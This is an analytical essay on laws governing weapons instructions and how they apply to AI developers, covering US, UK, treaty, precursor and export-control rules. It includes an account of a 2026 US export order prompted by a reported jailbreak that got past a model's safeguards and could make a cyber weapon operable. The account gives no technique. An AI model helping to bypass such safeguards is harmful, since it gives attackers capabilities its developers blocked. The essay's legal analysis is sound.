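Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone had posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. Congress eventually responded with section 842(p) of Title 18, which became law in 1999 and is the main American statute on weapons instructions. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, has four elements:

1. A person teaches or demonstrates the making or use of a weapon, or distributes information about making or using one "by any means". "Person" includes companies, and the information may cover the subject "in whole or in part".
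2. The weapon is an explosive, a destructive device such as a grenade or mine, or a weapon of mass destruction. That last term covers chemical and radiological weapons, so the section applies to all three kinds discussed here.
3. The person either intends someone to use the information for a violent crime, or knows that the particular recipient intends to do so.
4. The crime in view is a federal crime of violence.

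A person can be convicted even if nobody commits or attempts the violent crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, and a company can be fined $500,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003).

The fourth element has narrowed since that analysis. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, took its definition of a crime of violence from a general provision with two parts. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), an immigration case, the Supreme Court struck down the broader part as too vague. The remaining part covers only crimes that have as an element the use, attempted use or threatened use of force against another person or another's property. A plan to bomb a crowd should still qualify, but prosecutors can no longer argue that an offence qualifies because it is generally risky.

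### How free-speech law shaped it

The third element exists largely because of the First Amendment. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A manual that someone reads alone months later rarely meets that test. Courts have been less protective of people who train others to commit a specific crime, because such training is much like other help from an accomplice.

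Senator Dianne Feinstein's first version of the law, in 1995, would have punished anyone who distributed information on making explosives and intended or knew that it would be used for a crime. House and Senate negotiators dropped it, and Congress asked the Justice Department for a study instead. The department reported in 1997 that bomb instructions were easy to find, that a new offence would be useful, and that the proposal would be constitutional in most applications if Congress changed it slightly. The department's version required either intent to help someone commit a crime or knowledge that "a particular recipient" planned to commit one.

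The change is important for AI developers. A company with hundreds of millions of users can be nearly certain that a few of them mean harm, and under Feinstein's wording a prosecutor might have argued that this met the law's knowledge requirement. The law Congress passed rules out that argument because knowing that some users are dangerous doesn't count as knowing that a particular user is.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the family of a murder victim sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers. For the purposes of the case, the publisher conceded that it had intended to help criminals and had known they would use the book. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher. An AI developer is unlikely to make a similar concession.

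Two recent prosecutions, neither involving AI, show how much depends on what the defendant knew. An FBI informant asked Christopher Arthur, a veteran who sold manuals on explosives, for help against federal officers who might come to the informant's home. Arthur taught him to make bombs for that purpose, and a judge sentenced Arthur to 25 years in prison (Military Times' *Army vet gets 25 years for bomb-making class used to target cops* (2024)).

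Jordan Derrick of Missouri, by contrast, posted videos for anyone to watch. Prosecutors allege that Shamsud-Din Jabbar, who attacked New Orleans on the same day as the Las Vegas explosion, had downloaded the videos and built devices that matched the instructions in them. The devices did not detonate. In May 2026 a grand jury charged Derrick with distributing information on making explosives and brought three other charges over unlicensed manufacture and possession (Justice Department, *Sweet Springs, Missouri Man Indicted for Engaging in Business of Manufacturing Explosives*). His wife says the case violates his First Amendment rights, and a blogger who supports him predicted that prosecutors would "have a hard time proving 'intent'" (Military Times, 2026).

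The blogger may be right about the information charge. Jabbar's use of the videos is evidence of Jabbar's intent, but it does not prove that Derrick wanted an attack or had ever heard of Jabbar. A conviction would suggest that prosecutors can infer intent from the content of instructions offered to the public. Developers should watch the case for that reason, although a company that trains its model to refuse requests for such instructions is in a much better position than a man who made the videos.

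### Why a chatbot's answer rarely meets the test

A model is not a "person" under the statute, so the possible defendant is the company. Sending an answer to a user probably counts as distributing information, but a prosecutor would have difficulty proving the company's state of mind. The law usually bases a company's knowledge on what its people know, and no employee reads the question when software answers a stranger. Nobody at the company would therefore know about the user's plan, even if he typed it out in full. Intent would be no easier to prove, because the company has usually spent money trying to prevent such answers.

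This could change, as under the chemical weapons statute, once an employee had read a flagged conversation and understood the plan. The statute would apply to someone who adapts a freely downloadable model to teach bomb-making and gives it to an extremist group. Even though software writes every word, that person intends the instructions to be used for violence.

How far the First Amendment protects a model's output is also uncertain. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech. But even if the First Amendment gave less protection, a prosecutor under section 842(p) would still have to prove intent or knowledge, because the statute itself requires it.

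### The British offences start from the information

Section 54 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to provide instruction or training in making or using explosives, firearms, radioactive material, or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Making the instruction available generally is enough, so a prosecutor need not identify a recipient or prove what the instructor wanted. Receiving the instruction is also an offence. The accused has a defence if their purpose was wholly something other than assisting or taking part in terrorism. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

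Section 58, the offence of holding or viewing information useful to a terrorist, carries a maximum sentence of 15 years. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords limited the offence to information that by its nature calls for an explanation, so it covers a bomb manual but not a railway timetable.

Under section 118 of the Act, a defendant charged under either section has to produce enough evidence to raise the defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A British prosecutor can begin with the information and leave the defendant to raise an innocent explanation, whereas an American prosecutor must prove a guilty purpose, or knowledge of one, from the outset.

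Older British laws work in a similar way outside terrorism. Under the Explosive Substances Act 1883, a person who makes explosives in suspicious circumstances is guilty unless he can show a lawful purpose. The Supreme Court accepted in *R v Copeland* (2020) that private experiments may be such a purpose. Harry Whittaker, who kept a home laboratory in his mother's sheds, told police he was "just a nerdy kid doing science", but a jury still convicted him on several counts, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *DIY bombmaker found with cocktail of explosive substances in homemade laboratory convicted*.

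Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, has warned that these laws are poorly suited to chatbots. After talking to extremist characters on the chatbot site Character.AI, he wrote in January 2024 that only humans can commit terrorism offences and that it was hard to identify who would be legally responsible for a chatbot's output. In his report on the Terrorism Acts in 2023, published in 2025, he recommended that the government consider a new offence for computer programs designed to stir up hatred. This offence would cover a chatbot that an extremist built for that purpose, but not a general-purpose model that gives bomb instructions on request.

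### An attack by a user who hid his purpose

Suppose a user gives a chatbot an innocent reason for asking about explosives, the model answers, and he later bombs a market. He is guilty of murder in both the United States and Britain. In the United States, section 842(p) adds no further charge because it punishes only those who give instructions. In Britain, he probably committed an offence under section 58 when he read the answer, and another under section 54 by receiving instruction for terrorism. British police could have charged him before he bought any materials if they had found the conversation.

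The developer is not guilty under section 842(p), because the lie kept it from knowing his purpose. A British prosecutor could argue under section 54 that the developer had made instruction available, but would first have to establish that a developer "provides" instruction when its software composes an answer that nobody there has seen. British courts do not seem to have decided that point. The developer would also raise the defence that its purpose was wholly unconnected with terrorism, which seems hard to disprove.

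The safety staff have committed no offence in either country if they did not know, and their protective work should count as a reasonable excuse under section 58. If an analyst had realised the innocent reason was false and the company had kept answering, the company would face much greater legal risk in both countries. The law on reporting determines whether the analyst must also warn the police.

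So only the bomber faces prison, even if the safeguards were careless. I would not call that a flaw in section 842(p), because Congress wrote it for people who choose to help with violence, and civil courts normally handle carelessness.

### Would a civil claim fill the gap?

The victims could sue the developer for negligence, which requires no guilty knowledge. They would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that its safeguards fell short, and that the failure caused their injuries. American courts have been reluctant to hold companies liable when a criminal deliberately misuses a lawful product. After the Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued companies that had made the fertiliser in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), holding that the bombers' crime, which the makers could not reasonably have foreseen, broke the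 chain of causation.

An AI developer would have more trouble than a fertiliser maker arguing that misuse was unforeseeable, because it tests its own model for this danger and publishes some of the results. It can also monitor conversations, whereas a fertiliser maker cannot see what people do with its product after it is sold. But holding a company's tests against it would discourage testing, unless courts treated a failure to test as worse.

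Causation would often be harder to prove than foreseeability. In the Las Vegas case, OpenAI would argue that the same facts could be found with an online search, and the victims would have to show that getting them from the chatbot made a difference. In the Palm Springs case, the victims would have to separate the chatbot's contribution from that of a partner who supplied chemicals.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what other people post, but a model composes its own answers, so the protection may not cover them. Victims could also argue that the chatbot was a defective product. It is uncertain whether they would succeed, but the judge in *Garcia* let claims of that kind proceed. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further. It treats software as a product, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026,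 and does not let a manufacturer escape liability because a third party's act contributed to the damage. A claimant must still prove that the product was defective and caused the harm.

Civil liability could therefore fill part of the gap. It gives developers a reason to improve safeguards, and a lawsuit can force the release of records that the police never published. But victims can sue only after the harm has happened, and they need money and evidence to do so. Liability would not set a minimum standard in advance, and neither do the new AI statutes, which do not cover explosives.

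### The treaties on bombings and plastic explosives

The UN General Assembly adopted the International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings in 1997. The convention has been in force since 2001 and has around 170 parties. Under Article 2, a person commits an offence by unlawfully and intentionally placing or detonating "an explosive or other lethal device" in a public place, a government or infrastructure facility, or a public transport system. The person must intend to kill, cause serious injury, or cause destruction extensive enough to bring major economic loss. The convention defines a lethal device broadly enough to cover chemical and radiological attacks.

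The 1997 Terrorist Bombings Convention treats accomplices much as the 2005 nuclear terrorism convention does, so it too does not cover a developer that knows nothing of the plan. Article 15 requires states to take practicable measures against preparations for bombings, including the illegal activities of those who encourage, organise or knowingly finance them. Unlike the nuclear terrorism convention, it does not mention technical information.

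Most of the convention does not apply to an attack within one country if the attacker and victims are nationals of that country, the attacker is found there and no other state has a claim to jurisdiction. Both 2025 bombings were essentially domestic, so they fell almost entirely under American law. The duties to cooperate on prevention and evidence can still apply, which would help if the only record of a plot were on a foreign company's servers. Like the nuclear terrorism convention, this one excludes the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict.

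The other explosives treaty, the 1991 Montreal convention on marking plastic explosives, followed the bombings of a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie in 1988 and a UTA airliner over Niger in 1989. Its parties must prohibit the manufacture of plastic explosives without a chemical marker that equipment can detect, and must control the movement of unmarked stocks. The United States implements the treaty through other parts of section 842, which ban making, importing, exporting or possessing unmarked plastic explosives, with exceptions for old stocks.

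Marking applies to the explosive itself, so it works regardless of where a bomber learned to make bombs. But the convention covers only one class of factory-made explosive, and a home-made bomb would not normally contain a marker, so the convention would have made no difference in the Las Vegas or Palm Springs attacks.

### Controls on ingredients

EU Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, deals with home-made explosives more directly. It bars members of the public from buying, possessing or using certain precursors above set concentrations, though a member state may license some of them. Sellers must check that business customers have a plausible trade use. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, and businesses must report significant losses and thefts within the same period.

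This regulation requires a shop assistant in Lyon who becomes suspicious of a customer buying a listed chemical to tell the authorities, but it places no such duty on a company whose chatbot told the customer what to buy. There are good reasons for the difference. Few people need a concentrated precursor at home, whereas students, novelists and worried parents all ask about explosives, and reporting them would produce many false alarms.

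The United States licenses dealers in finished explosives, and anyone who discovers a theft or loss from stock must report it within 24 hours. Its controls on precursors are patchier. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which the Department of Homeland Security began in 2007, required around 3,200 high-risk sites to secure dangerous chemicals against theft and sabotage. Companies also had to check certain staff and visitors against the government's list of suspected terrorists. Congress let the programme's authority expire on 28 July 2023 and had apparently not restored it by December 2026. The department can still advise sites and inspect those that agree to it, but cannot enforce the standards.

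Reviving the programme might not have stopped Bartkus, because it protected large stocks at industrial sites, and his partner allegedly bought a precursor and had it shipped. A 2007 law is closer to his case. It requires the department to register buyers and sellers of one common precursor, but the department proposed rules in 2011 and never completed them. Completing them, or adopting something like the European rules, would do more against a bomber with a chatbot than most rules on chatbots could, for the same reason that guarding radioactive sources does.

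### States and the talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty prohibits armies from using AI to design an otherwise lawful bomb. Governments have instead focused on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention.

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has met in Geneva since 2017. Its current mandate, from 2023, was to agree by consensus on elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether that would be a binding treaty, and to report to the review conference of November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly backed further talks by 166 votes to 3, but Russia voted against, and under the consensus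 rule in Geneva a single objection can block an agreement.

After the review conference, states still have no binding treaty on autonomous weapons in force. A new protocol would take effect six months after 20 states had accepted it, and would bind only the states that accepted it. The talks also cover only one part of military AI, which is who or what decides to attack. Even a strict protocol would still let a government use an AI model to design explosives that a soldier fires.

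## Export controls and the US order of June 2026 against two AI models

A government can use export controls to stop companies from sending weapons knowledge abroad, even if it lets its own army use AI to design explosives. The criminal laws on chemical, radiological and explosive weapons mostly apply to people who know of a violent plan or share in it. Export rules are stricter, because a company breaks them by sending controlled technology abroad without a licence, even if nobody involved means any harm. They could therefore apply to an AI developer that has no intention of helping an attack. In June 2026 the United States used export law against Anthropic, although the concern was hacking rather than poisons or bombs.

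### Resolution 1540 and "related materials"

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, less than three months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. The resolution forbids states to support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires states to pass laws against those actors. Every state must also secure "related materials", watch for them at borders, control their export and punish violations.

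The resolution defines related materials as "materials, equipment and technology" that could help someone design, develop, make or use the weapons, provided that a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list covers them. Because the definition includes technology, a written method can count as a related material. The definition also covers design, which avoids the argument over whether designing a molecule on a computer counts as "development" under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a chatbot's answer is a related material only if some list covers the information in it, so the scope of this duty depends on lists that other bodies write.

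Later Security Council resolutions are more relevant to AI. In the preamble to Resolution 1977 (2011), the Council recognised that states need to control intangible transfers of technology and access to information useful for weapons of mass destruction. Resolution 2325 (2016) calls on states to take account of rapid advances in science and technology. A government could cite both to support regulating the information about nerve agents that AI models give foreign users, but neither requires such regulation, because a preamble creates no duty and each state decides which controls are appropriate. The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 collects national reports and arranges help for governments, but it cannot punish a state with weak laws.

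The resolution does not cover radiological weapons or conventional explosives, so a state would not breach it by letting a company export advice on dirty bombs. However, a party to the 2005 nuclear terrorism convention would have to act if the company knew what the advice was for.

### The Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The "arrangements" in that definition include the Australia Group, which governments formed in 1985 after UN investigators confirmed the use of chemical weapons in the war between Iran and Iraq. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients through ordinary trade. The group now has 42 member countries and the EU. Its chemical lists cover more than 80 precursors, equipment for chemical plants and some software. They also cover technology directly associated with warfare agents or with the listed items, including technical help given by telephone or electronically.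 The group has similar lists for biological weapons but none for radiological weapons or explosives.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members, began work in 1996 as the successor to the Cold War committee that kept Western technology from the Soviet bloc. Its munitions list covers chemical warfare agents, bombs, military explosives, and radioactive materials "selected or modified" to cause more casualties, as well as the technology required to develop or produce them. The list does not cover ordinary radioactive sources used in hospitals, although a terrorist could more easily get one of these than a material prepared for war.

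Neither group is based on a treaty. Members agree on the lists by consensus, but each government decides which licences to grant. A member that ignored a list would break a political promise and might also fall short of its duty under Resolution 1540 to have appropriate controls. That duty is the closest the lists come to having force in international law.

Neither group appears to have put AI models on its lists in 2025 or 2026. The United States copies both sets of lists into its own rules, so any control on models that either group agreed would normally appear there. The United States created its only entry for model weights on its own and deleted it in November 2026. Both groups meet in private, so members may have discussed AI without outsiders knowing.

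A Wassenaar control on AI would need the consent of Russia, which is a member. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several other members have coordinated national controls on items such as quantum computers outside the arrangement. Agreement would be easier in the Australia Group, which includes neither Russia nor China, but its controls on models would not bind China, which together with the United States develops almost all the leading ones.

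Wassenaar members have previously controlled software based on what it can do. In 2013 they agreed to control systems that deliver and operate "intrusion software", which breaks into computers. Security researchers complained that they would need licences to tell colleagues abroad about a flaw, and in 2017 members exempted disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. A control on AI advice about toxic chemicals would need similar exemptions for doctors, inspectors and emergency planners who work across borders.

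### The exemption for public information

Both groups exempt technology "in the public domain", which means technology made available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Copyright doesn't count as such a restriction, so a chemistry textbook on sale is in the public domain. Both groups also exempt basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. Governments saw little point in licensing information that anyone could read, and they didn't want customs officials supervising science.

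The exemption depends on the information, not on who receives it or why. An exporter can explain a published reaction to a foreign student without a licence, but may need one to explain an unpublished production method to the same student. Someone who knows the listener is planning an attack cannot use the exemption as a defence to the criminal charges described earlier.

AI models learn largely from public text, so much of what they could say about weapons is exempt. But the worry about AI is mostly that a model can select, explain and correct information for someone who could not do so alone. The definition of "public domain" suits documents, which are either published or not. A model might combine a hundred published facts into a plan that no one has published, and it's unclear whether that plan is in the public domain. Under the stricter reading, it isn't, because nobody has made the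 plan itself available. A licensing official would still have to show that the plan contained technology for a listed item.

### How American rules treat technical information

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its control list numbers each category of item and includes the precursors and equipment on the Australia Group's lists. The State Department's arms rules cover chemical warfare agents and military explosives.

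The Commerce rules define technology as information for developing, producing or using an item. The list generally controls only the technology "required" for a listed item, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for giving the item its controlled characteristics. General chemistry is therefore not controlled just because a weapons maker would need it.

OpenAI requires applicants to be "US persons" because of the deemed-export rule. The rule applies only if someone "releases" controlled technology to a foreigner, for example by explaining it or letting that person inspect it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that "potential access" is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

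The American version of the public-domain exemption covers "published" technology and software, including anything posted on the internet for anyone to use. Published material is outside the regulations unless it is classified or falls under a special rule for encryption.

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had treated remote access to cloud software as outside export control so long as the provider transferred no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that a company renting out computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". By the same reasoning, letting a person in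 Berlin send questions to a model on a server in Virginia would not export the model, because the person receives answers while the model stays in Virginia.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown's lawyers see the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The inference is fair but not conclusive, since legislatures sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

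### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement expressly included deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in San Francisco. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*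 (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's account.

The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models that night for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that the company had received only verbal evidence.

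The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, who said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a bypass that could make a "cyber weapon" operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same.

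Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government never published its evidence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, later told Congress that the letter was based on a risk evaluation and not, as a newspaper report had suggested, on a call from Amazon's chief executive. When a member asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers had a higher opinion of the original safeguards than the order suggested.

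### Partial exemption, withdrawal and lawsuit

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained under export control, perhaps because far more people could use it.

Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his post, which cited the Bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. The company promised the government earlier access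 to its most capable models and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks.

Legion LegalTech, a Californian customer of Anthropic that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to the models. It asked a federal judge in Washington to set the order aside and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic was not a party. Legion dropped the case after the withdrawal, according to Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

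### Why lawyers called the order novel

Lutnick's letter gave two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

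This kind of notice is called an "is-informed" letter. Commerce has often sent them to American chip companies about particular customers in China. It doesn't make the letters public, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains, and it doesn't need to invite comments before sending them. Kessler told Congress that the letters also don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

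Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the June 2026 order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. A letter to Lutnick from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) likewise called it "a significant new application" of export law.

Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Under the regulations, technology must be required for some other item, and Lutnick did not name one.

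Commerce also treated access to a model as an export, contrary to its own advisory opinions. Users of Fable 5 never see its weights or code. The *Harvard Law Review* essay predicts that Commerce will reply that access amounts to release because of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. The essay counters that the deemed-export rule does not cover the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, so it would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly.

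The order's geographical reach was also new. The military-intelligence rule applies to named countries, but the letter covered foreigners everywhere, including, for example, Canadian programmers. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

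Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is less critical of the government and thinks the legal framework is at least plausible. He distinguishes three things Commerce might control: the weights, the dangerous answers and all access to the running model. The weights fit export law best but never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards. Dangerous answers might count as technology. To ban all access, Commerce would also have to argue that the company's filters do not work.

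The critics have the better case on access because they can quote the Bureau's own published position, but they might still have lost in court. Judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, and Congress has exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual court review of agency action. Legion would therefore have had to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers altogether or had violated the Constitution.

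### Could Commerce do the same over weapons knowledge?

Because there is no judgment in the Legion case, the order is a precedent only for what Commerce is willing to do, though that may be enough to influence companies. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route in the president's executive order of 2 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI agreed to a request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

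For chemical weapons, Commerce would have firmer legal grounds than it had for hacking. The regulations already require a licence for any item subject to them if the exporter knows that it will be used to make chemical weapons anywhere in the world, and BIS can impose the requirement by letter. They also forbid American people and companies from knowingly supporting foreign chemical weapons work, even if they provide only a service. A company that kept answering a foreign user it knew was designing a nerve agent could break that rule, and Commerce would not have to prove that an answer is an export. The regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so the company could break the rule without being certain of what the user was doing.

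Rozenshtein's argument about dangerous answers also applies fairly well to chemical weapons. Commerce's control list includes precursors and plant equipment, so an answer that supplied the technology required to produce them could be controlled too. An answer that repeated a textbook would not need a licence, because published information is exempt. Only answers that went beyond published material would need one, and those could help an attacker most. A company cannot apply for a licence for each answer, so it would have to refuse the whole subject to foreign users. Developers' safeguards already try to refuse dangerous requests from anyone.

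It is less clear how export controls apply to advice on explosives. The State Department's arms rules restrict "defense services", which include helping a foreigner design or produce a listed military item. Detailed advice on a military explosive might qualify. Advice on a home-made bomb probably would not, because its ingredients are mostly ordinary goods.

Export law is weakest on radiological weapons. The Commerce regulations' special rules on weapons of mass destruction cover nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, but do not mention dirty bombs. To restrict information about them, Commerce would have to rely on the disputed grounds it used in June or find a listed item to which the information related.

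For all three weapon types, export controls apply only to foreigners. Livelsberger and Bartkus, who set off the bombs in Las Vegas and California, were Americans using chatbots in the United States, so no export took place. The June order also affected Americans, but only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. A company that checked passports could have kept serving Americans and blocked only foreigners, regardless of the danger any of them posed.

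The order also set no standard for a developer's safeguards. It stopped the company from supplying the models, and the government and the company then worked out in private what would end the ban. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters rather than transparent rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and open process.

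The secrecy also relates to Hare's complaint that work on AI and these weapons happens out of public view. The public learned of the June letter because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg obtained a copy. If Commerce sent a similar letter about chemical weapons to a company that kept quiet, outsiders might never find out the rule existed.

### The control on model weights

For a time, the American control list had an entry for the most advanced models. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, that created control number 4E091 for model weights, the learned numbers that let their holder run and alter a model.

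The entry covered the weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, more than BIS believed any existing model had used. Exporters would need a licence for every destination, and BIS would presume refusal for destinations outside a group of trusted countries. The rule would also apply to weights trained abroad on chips or computers subject to American controls. An exception would let companies from the trusted countries receive weights without a licence, but they would have to meet security conditions if they stored them in other countries (Mondaq, 2025).

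The control exempted published weights and the weights of any closed model trained with less computing power than the most powerful published model. Publishing a more powerful model would therefore have exempted more closed models.

Commerce never enforced the rule. In May 2025, under President Trump, the department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it called bad for innovation and burdensome for companies. It formally did so in a new rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule removed 4E091 and the related rule on weights trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

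The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. Suppliers must ask data centres who their customers are, and an operator that later starts providing that much computing power to such companies also needs permission (National Law Review, 2026).

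WilmerHale's lawyers note that this departs from the old guidance that providing computing capacity is not subject to the regulations. Commerce has now moved twice in one year towards controlling services as well as goods. But the November rule covers large amounts of computing power for companies, not what a model may tell a user, so it does not affect a chemist in Shanghai who asks an American chatbot about a toxic chemical.

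In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that the Diffusion Rule was easy to drop because it did not specify what harm it was meant to prevent. Biden had used the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in a 2023 executive order and justified it partly by the danger that models would help non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the threshold was based only on the computing power used in training. When the next administration weighed the rule against industry and diplomatic interests, it did not have to explain what would happen to the weapons risk.

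They also argue that small, specialised systems can be dangerous with far less computing power. Their examples are military targeting systems, but the 2022 experiment with toxic molecules is a better example for chemical weapons, since a small company ran it with a drug-design model that 4E091 would not have covered. The threshold did have advantages, because a regulator can measure computing power before anyone has tested the model, and large general models are the ones novices are likely to ask for help. But it was a poor guide to which models contain dangerous information about chemistry.

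### What covers weights now

Since November, the American control list has had no entry specific to model weights. Unpublished weights from an American company probably fall into the class for unlisted items. Exporters can send such items to most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed destinations or blacklisted buyers, and not for a use the regulations prohibit, such as making chemical weapons. BIS warned in May 2025 that companies may need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a buyer will use them to train a model for a Chinese company's work on weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence.

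Commerce can still send a letter about a particular model, and it would have a stronger case if the letter covered the model's weights. Someone who receives the weights has the technology itself and not just its answers, so giving a foreigner access to them is probably a release, according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay. The June letter covered any transfer of the two models, but that control ended with the withdrawal.

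These rules restrict sending weights but do not cover their theft. A thief who copied a model and gave it to a foreign weapons programme would commit several crimes, but the company would not normally have exported anything. The Diffusion Rule's security conditions would have required some holders of weights abroad to guard them, but those conditions have been dropped.

### Weights that anyone can download

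Many developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Weights available on the internet without restrictions count as published, so the Commerce regulations do not cover them, and neither the developer who posts them nor a foreign user who downloads them needs a licence. The Wassenaar Arrangement has a similar exemption for material in the public domain, so other members' controls would normally not cover open weights either.

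The exemption made sense for textbooks because banning the export of a book that anyone can buy achieves nothing. It suits open-weight models less well, because a model can answer questions and correct a user's mistakes, which a textbook cannot do. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that developers cannot recall weights after release and that users can remove the built-in safeguards. When a model runs on someone else's computer, no employee of the developer reads flagged conversations, so the company also never gains the knowledge that much of the criminal law depends on.

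Licence terms have not done much to prevent prohibited uses. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models although the licence prohibited it. They also found no common international standard for deciding when an advanced model is safe to publish. One company may withhold a model it considers too dangerous, while another publishes something similar after hardly any testing.

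Open weights benefit universities and small companies, which can study and adapt models they could never afford to train, and independent researchers, who can look for dangers without a developer's permission. Özcan and colleagues propose that how openly a model is released should depend on how well its developer has shown that it is safe, rather than a ban.

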